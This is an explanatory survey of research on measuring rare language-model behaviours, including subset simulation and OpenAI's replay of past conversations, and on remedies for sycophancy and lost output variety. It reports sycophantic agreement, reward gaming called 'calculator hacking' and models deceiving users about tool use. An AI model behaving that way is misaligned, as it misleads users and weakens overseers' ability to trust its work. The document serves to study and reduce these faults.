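Two approaches can estimate how often a model produces a rare target token across many prompts. Importance sampling, applied here to inputs instead of replies, favours inputs that raise the target token's score. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. One version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every sample of one part with every sample of the other, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.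 The estimate will be wrong if the parts are dependent despite being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when the search finds no examples. Like extrapolation, the forecasts of Jones and colleagues rely on the assumption that the common cases contain enough information about the rare ones.

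In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) cite work by Cao and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues on rare outcomes over a distribution of inputs, as well as work that uses a model's internal representations to guide the estimate. They object that most existing methods need a narrowly defined output, a fixed prompt or access to the model's internals. Their program, RareTrap, needs only prompts and replies.

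### Reaching a rare event in steps

RareTrap uses subset simulation, a method that engineers developed for estimating small failure probabilities. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For thresholds L₁ < L₂ < L₃ on a reply's score,

P(score ≥ L₃) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₃, given ≥ L₂).

The program chooses the intermediate thresholds as it goes:

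1. It draws 1,000 random prompts, gets a reply to each and sets L₁ so that a tenth of the replies reach it.
2. It keeps those 100 prompts and changes them repeatedly at random, rejecting any change that takes the score below L₁. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, all with scores of at least L₁.
3. It sets L₂ so that a tenth of the new set reaches it, and repeats the process.
4. When a tenth or more of a set reaches the target, it multiplies the shares together.

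Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often Olmo 3 Instruct writes at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the first set of replies had at least 479 tokens, a tenth of the second had at least 992, and 38.5% of the third had at least 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%. The run required 2,800 replies.

The saving is greater for rarer events. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes four steps and 3,700 replies. If the samples in each step were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and plain sampling would need about 278,000 replies to match it. In practice the error is larger, because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

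RareTrap's probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, and replaces each point with the nearest token, so the 40 tokens need not form a sentence. Eshra and colleagues say the results are controlled reference measures and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

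They tested overlong replies and extreme repetition. With Qwen3-0.6B as the small model, the estimated chance of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. (In the text they give the lowest figure as 0.39%, overlooking one of their own results.) Changing the small model changed some estimates drastically. GPT-OSS-20B's estimated chance of an overlong reply was 30.5% when its own embeddings defined the prompts and 1.8% when Qwen3-0.6B's did. The same switch raised Mistral 7B's estimate from 1.9% to 9.0%, reversing the order of the two models.

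A comparison between models can be unfair even when they share a set of prompts. GPT-5.4 gave overlong replies about 1.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 0.03%, but the provider's safety filter had blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. The two models also had different reasoning settings.

In four cases, Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times and compared the results with plain sampling. The average estimate was always inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check this way.

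Adapting the method to sycophancy would require a graded score and a better source of prompts. Tied scores could be a problem, because the program assumes that exactly a tenth of the replies pass each threshold, and a judge that rates in round numbers might give 30% of replies the same score. The method could also fail if the most sycophantic replies came from prompts unlike those that produce mild flattery, since the program reaches extreme scores only through moderate ones.

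### Replaying real conversations

A company with many users can take its prompts from their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. A second model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

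The data cover about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI also has a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. On the categories covered by that set, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. Prompts that are useful for finding failures can evidently be poor at predicting how common those failures will be.

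Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it had updated the method after the model's release. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation was closer than a simple guess that each rate would stay the same, but it was no better on average. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The guess that rates would stay the same would probably also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

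The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and found that changes in users' conversations mattered less. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

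The method can miss new kinds of misbehaviour that are rarer than its detection threshold, which the team set at about 0.003% of replies, or 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a company that handles a billion messages a day could have 30,000 cases a day. Because the simulation draws one new reply per conversation, it estimates the average rate well but can't show whether the risk is concentrated in a few prompts or spread across many. Drawing 100 more replies to each conversation where the misbehaviour appeared would help to distinguish the two.

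The sample of real conversations is also incomplete, because the team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats. Forecasts based on it were weaker but still informative.

### Choosing the prompts and reporting the result

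These sources of prompts suit different questions.

| | Prompts | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random tokens from stated lists | How accurate an estimation method is |
| Eshra and colleagues | Token strings made from random numbers | How models compare on one artificial source |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts that a model wrote to draw out a behaviour | How risk grows as one kind of prompt-writer makes more attempts |
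| Williams and colleagues | Past ChatGPT conversations | How common a behaviour will be among similar users |

A tester can measure how often a model gives sycophantic replies to difficult prompts, then weight that rate by how often such prompts occur in real use. Suppose 2% of conversations contain a leading question, and the model gives a sycophantic reply in 5% of those and 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. If 10% of conversations contained leading questions, the same model would have an overall rate of about 0.51%.

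To estimate such a rate efficiently, a tester can sample each group in proportion to its share of conversations times the standard deviation of its hits, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's hit rate. In this example, 31% of the replies would go to leading questions, although they make up 2% of use. Weighting the two groups' rates by their real shares then gives the overall rate with about a fifth as many replies as plain sampling would need. The tester needs a pilot to estimate each group's p and data from real use to estimate its share.

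A tail estimate is hard to interpret without its prompts, settings, score, threshold and uncertainty. An invented report might read: "We randomly sampled 20,000 requests for feedback on writing from one month of conversations. The model replied once to each, at temperature 1 and with its standard system prompt. Our judge, whose instructions we publish, scored 22 replies at 80 or more out of 100 for unwarranted praise. This is a rate of 0.11%, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.17%."

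Testers should choose the threshold as carefully as the prompts. In the Olmo 3 example, lowering it from 992 tokens to 479 would make the event ten times as common. When calculating the interval, a tester who draws several replies per prompt should resample whole prompts, with all their replies, so that 20 replies to one unusual prompt don't count as 20 separate findings. The interval covers only sampling error, so the report should separately discuss mistakes by the judge and changes in the questions users ask.

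## What reduces sycophancy and what restores variety

A developer can try to reduce sycophancy or restore variety by changing the reward, the training examples, the training objective, or the prompts and sampling method used with the finished model. Most of these remedies have drawbacks. A model trained to resist pressure may also ignore good evidence, and a model pushed to vary its replies may write nonsense.

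### A penalty on agreement

Under the tilt formula, preference tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over replies that agree with the user's false claim and m₀ is the same average over replies that correct it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the tuned model that keeps agreement from rising above its level before tuning. They measured its size by KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the ordinary tuned model and π is the corrected one.

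Splitting this divergence into parts gives the answer. If π agrees with probability s and π* with probability s*, then

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(s ‖ s*) + s × KL(among agreeing replies) + (1 − s) × KL(among corrections).

The last two terms are zero if π keeps the tuned model's proportions within each group. The first term grows as s moves away from s*. If tuning has raised agreement above its starting share p, the best permitted value is therefore s = p. The smallest change then scales down the probabilities of all agreeing replies by one factor and scales up those of all corrections by another.

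Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing reply has exactly this effect, because it multiplies their weights by exp(−βλ). The penalty cancels the rise when exp(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀, so

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

The right penalty depends on how strongly training favours high-reward replies. In the earlier invented example, 30% of the starting replies agree with a false claim. Of those agreeing replies, 99% earn 0.5 less reward than a correction and 1% earn 3 more.

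| | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement after ordinary tuning | 26% | 65% | 99.9% |
| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.74 | 1.85 |
| Agreement with the penalty | 26% | 30% | 30% |

The penalty affects how often the model agrees, but not the mix of agreeing replies. At β = 2, the rare high-reward replies grow from 1% to 92% of all agreeing replies, with or without the penalty. If those replies eloquently defend the user's mistake, then nearly all agreeing replies will do so.

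The penalty also does not remove sycophancy that existed before preference tuning. SmolLM3 sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time both after SFT and after preference tuning, so the penalty would have had almost nothing to remove on that test.

To apply the penalty, a developer must know which prompts contain false claims and have a detector for agreement during training. Estimating m₁ and m₀ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all prompts with false claims. This keeps average agreement at its starting level, though agreement can still rise on some prompts. Building the detector is harder, because agreement is often implicit, as when a reply selects only the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways it misses.

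If the developer mistook true claims for false ones, the model would reject true claims more often. Suppose a model would agree with a true claim 90% of the time, and the developer wrongly penalizes agreement by 0.5 at β = 4. The odds of agreement fall by a factor of e², so the model agrees only 55% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made sycophancy less common under best-of-N selection.

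### Training examples that resist the user

Synthetic data changes the training examples instead of the reward. A developer takes questions with known answers, adds a user who pushes for a wrong answer, and trains the model to give the right one anyway. Wei and colleagues developed the best-known version. A developer could also filter agreeable examples out of the SFT data, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* only identified candidates for removal and did not test the effect of removing them.

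If the user in the training data is always wrong, a model can succeed by never changing its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this side effect in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It measured how often a model dropped a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" It also measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one. A good remedy should lower the first rate without lowering the second.

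Each model was trained with DPO, separately on each of four question sets. One version learned only to hold firm under pressure, and another learned from examples of both kinds.

| Model | Trained to hold firm: gave in less | Of these, also corrected itself less | Trained on both: improved on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 4 sets | 3 | 3 of 4 sets |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 of 4 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
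| Gemma 3 4B | 4 of 4 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 of 4 | – | 1 of 4 |

The worst case was Llama 3.1 on fact-checking questions. Training it to hold firm cut the rate at which it gave in by 33 percentage points, but also cut its use of the reference notes by 54 points. On numerical reasoning questions, the same model's use of evidence fell by 18 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 53 when the user presented it as their own view. Some losses were much smaller, since the table counts a drop of any size under either wording, including one of only 1.2 points. Qwen3 rarely gave in before the training, but did so more often afterward because of it.

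Training on both kinds of example is clearly better but still failed in seven of the 16 cases. Ma and colleagues report the same trade-off when they steered the activations and when they used SFT on the preferred replies, in the style of Wei and colleagues. The neurons and attention heads behind the two behaviours overlapped substantially, which may explain why changing only one is hard.

None of the test users stated a true answer without evidence, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the trained models reject true claims. But a model that has learned to disregard a correct reference note seems unlikely to accept an unsupported claim.

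*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests why this happens. It finds that sycophancy is partly a model's ordinary updating on a claim and its apparent support, whoever makes the claim, and warns that suppressing it could make models less responsive to context in general. This trade-off may be weaker in models that reason at length. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when a model could not finish its reasoning, but not when it had enough room to finish.

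### Asking the model to check the claim first

Anyone can add an instruction to a prompt, because doing so doesn't require changing the model's weights. But simply telling a model to be careful achieves little. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), telling models to check their answer, or to allow for errors in the question, improved accuracy by only 1.6% to 3.6%. The paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning, improved it by 31.9% to 46.4%, but it requires another round of training.

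A specific instruction can reduce sycophancy much more than a general one. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far a model's agreement shifts when the wording of a prompt pushes it one way or the other. Across six models, telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking it to work out what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and the paper reports that the models still responded to genuine evidence.

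On those results, the counterfactual prompt looks better than training a model to hold firm. But the prompt closely resembles the test, since both compare opposite suggestions. It might be less effective against excessive praise or emotional validation, where there is often no opposite claim to consider. The prompt also requires extra reasoning on every request.

The reasoning itself probably accounts for some of the benefit. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that written reasoning protected a model's right answers from sycophantic changes more than its wrong ones. Training models to hold firm often lacked this selectivity.

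### Preserving variety during training

*Soft Preference Learning.* The KL penalty combines two quantities. One is the entropy of the tuned model, H(π), which is higher when its replies are more spread out. The other is the cross-entropy, H(π, π₀), which is higher when the tuned model gives replies that were unlikely before tuning. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so an ordinary penalty gives both the same weight. Slocum and colleagues give them separate weights, here called a and c, and

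maximise E[r] + a × H(π) − c × H(π, π₀).

The solution is

π ∝ π₀^(c/a) × exp(r/a).

Setting a = c = 1/β gives the ordinary tilt formula. Raising a with c fixed flattens the distribution over whole replies, and the ratio a/c acts as a temperature. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, 60% of raters prefer one of them, and c is 0.1.

| Whole-reply temperature (a/c) | 1 (ordinary tuning) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
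|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the majority's reply | 98% | 88% | 69% | 60% |

A gentler ordinary tilt could also reproduce the 60%, but it would preserve more of the starting model's bias. In the earlier example, the starting model gave one reply 99% of the time, although 80% of raters preferred the other. Tuning at β = 1 reduced the unpopular reply's share only to 96%. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, its share would fall to 28%, much closer to the 20% of raters who preferred it.

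Slocum and colleagues tested the method by training copies of Mistral 7B and drawing 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. It also beat min-p, top-p and top-k sampling (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens) in six of them.

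The method solved 10% more of the hardest school mathematics problems than ordinary DPO, with 128 attempts at each, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Quality also declines as the whole-reply temperature rises. In one sample story at a temperature of 2, the doctor has a new name, but the sentence introducing an estranged brother barely makes sense.

*A changed reward.* GX-Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary objective and adjust the reward. Since tuning preserves the starting ratio between equally good replies, they give the rarer ones a bonus that cancels it. For any two replies above a quality threshold, the reward difference becomes

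r(b) − r(a) = (1/β) × log(π₀(a) / π₀(b)),

and the ideal tuned model gives both with equal probability. Suppose a starting model suggests one good gift 60% of the time and another 10%. At β = 10, the rarer idea needs a bonus of only log(6)/10, or about 0.18.

This method equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of ideas. A long reply usually has a far lower starting probability than a short one, so it gets a larger bonus even if it says nothing new. The quality threshold also has to exclude bad writing that would otherwise earn a bonus for being improbable. The test with ordinary chat prompts was a weak test of any remedy, because standard training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers.

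Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Karouzos and colleagues cite as a remedy, changes the examples that DPO learns from. The developer draws many replies to a prompt, sets a quality threshold, and pairs an unusual reply above the threshold, as the preferred one, with a common reply below it, as the rejected one. Training then favours rarity as well as quality. Because the rejected reply is common, DivPO should also avoid the narrowing that DPO can cause by making rare replies less likely.

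The drawback of DivPO is that the preferred reply may not be the best one available. The threshold also affects sycophancy. If the scorer gives criticism low scores, a candid reply will fall below the threshold, and DivPO will train the model to flatter in unusual ways.

Spectrum Tuning trains on tasks where many answers are valid. It shows the model several draws from the same distribution, rather than one reply per prompt, so that the model learns to match the spread. The data must contain real variation, which rules out replies from one or two repetitive teacher models.

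Skobelev and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train models on many human answers to the same questions. Their ratio R is 1 when a model's answers match each other as often as people's do. After training on about 3,000 survey answers, the median R was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. When the answers were programs, fine-tuning also reduced variety towards the human level in models whose answers had varied more than people's.

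Fine-tuning on a small dataset can reduce variety. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level, but early fine-tuning on one survey raised its ratio to 2.22, which means it had less than half as many effective choices as people did. More data brought the ratio back down. The improvement held for respondents whose answers were not in the training data, but that is an easier test than new questions. The method also imitates the target population, so answers from people who flatter would be poor training data for an honest critic.

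### Changing how replies are drawn

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to try to restore variety in a finished model. When a choice depends on one token, this flattens the odds just as applying the temperature to whole replies would. But it also makes bad tokens more likely at each step, and the risk adds up over a long reply. If a higher temperature raises the probability of a nonsense token from 0.01% to 1% at each step, the share of 100-token replies with no nonsense falls from 99% to 37%.

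Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this by dropping every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the earlier essay example, "great" has a probability of 60%. A fraction of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 6%, so "weak", at 4%, is dropped. The rule removes some nonsense, but it can also remove rare criticism.

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p with a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of replies had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% were still above 0.7. They concluded that lasting solutions would have to come from training.

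Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering made Olmo 3 Think repetitive. They put an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model went straight to its answer. Apart from small exceptions, variety did not recover at any training stage. The largest exception was for stories, where the average distance in meaning between replies rose by 0.046 after post-training had cut it by 0.34. Accuracy fell by 8% on formatting instructions, 18% on school mathematics and 32% on geometry. They concluded that changes at inference time, without further training, cannot fix the collapse.

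Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler, min-p, is not evidence against other methods. They add that the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected show no gain in diversity from it. (Schaeffer was also the lead author of the reanalysis of those ratings.) The team then tested five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" on 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and choose a different approach.

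All five prompts increased variety on most embedding measures. With the poet prompt, the effective number of dimensions of one model's replies rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Extra length can't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest replies. Among replies that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts.

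The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of replies that the labeller could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those replies may have been original and others incoherent, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality.

These results are compatible because one team changed the sampler, another removed the reasoning and the third changed the request. Min-p and suppressed reasoning did little, but the prompting results show that variety can rise without retraining. They don't show that prompting restores what training removed, since Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with its own default replies and not with a base model. Jiang and colleagues also wanted a solution that needs no effort from users, which a company could provide by adding the instructions itself.

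### Asking for several replies at once

Verbalized Sampling also changes the request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". Software then draws one joke from the list. A model that nearly always tells the same joke has to write four others to fill the list. The method needs no access to the weights, but the model has to write five replies for each one the user sees.

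The model writes a stated probability such as "0.35" by drawing tokens, as it writes any other text, and nothing in this process makes the number match how often the model tells that joke when asked for one. A model might write 0.35 next to a joke that it tells in 90% of separate conversations. The list also omits other jokes the model could tell, each entry depends on the ones before it, and another run may give a different list.

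The stated numbers don't describe how the model behaves when asked normally, so a tester can't use them to estimate per-prompt risk, even when software uses them to draw from the list.

Asking a model to state probabilities with its answers may add little variety beyond what a plain request for all the answers produces. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two prompts by how much of the range of possible answers each list covered. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 90% with stated probabilities and 89% without them, while GPT-4o covered 84% with them and 90% without. Another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, uses random strings as a source of variety, according to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026).

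### Whether one remedy solves both problems

None of these experiments measured sycophancy and variety together. The formulas show that reducing one problem can either help or worsen the other.

The agreement penalty preserves the tuned model's proportions within each kind of reply, so it can't bring back a correction that tuning has made rare compared with other corrections. Its effect on the variety of verdicts depends on how often the model agreed before tuning. If agreement rose from 50% to 95% during tuning, the penalty restores an even split. If agreement rose from 5% to 50%, the penalty makes the verdicts more uniform, because the model goes back to correcting the user 95% of the time.

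Restoring variety can likewise raise or lower sycophancy. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to agree with a user or correct them, and 60% of raters prefer agreement. Ordinary tuning at β = 10 makes the model agree 98% of the time, and Soft Preference Learning at a whole-reply temperature of 2 reduces this to 88%. If 60% of raters prefer the correction instead, the same change raises agreement from 2% to 12%.

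A direct test would train four copies of one SFT model: one with ordinary tuning, one with the agreement penalty, one with Soft Preference Learning and one with both. Researchers would sample many replies from each copy to prompts with true and false claims, then label each reply's verdict on the claim and its main idea. Replies to true claims would show whether a model had merely learned to disagree, and the main-idea labels would show whether a model's corrections of false claims were still all the same.
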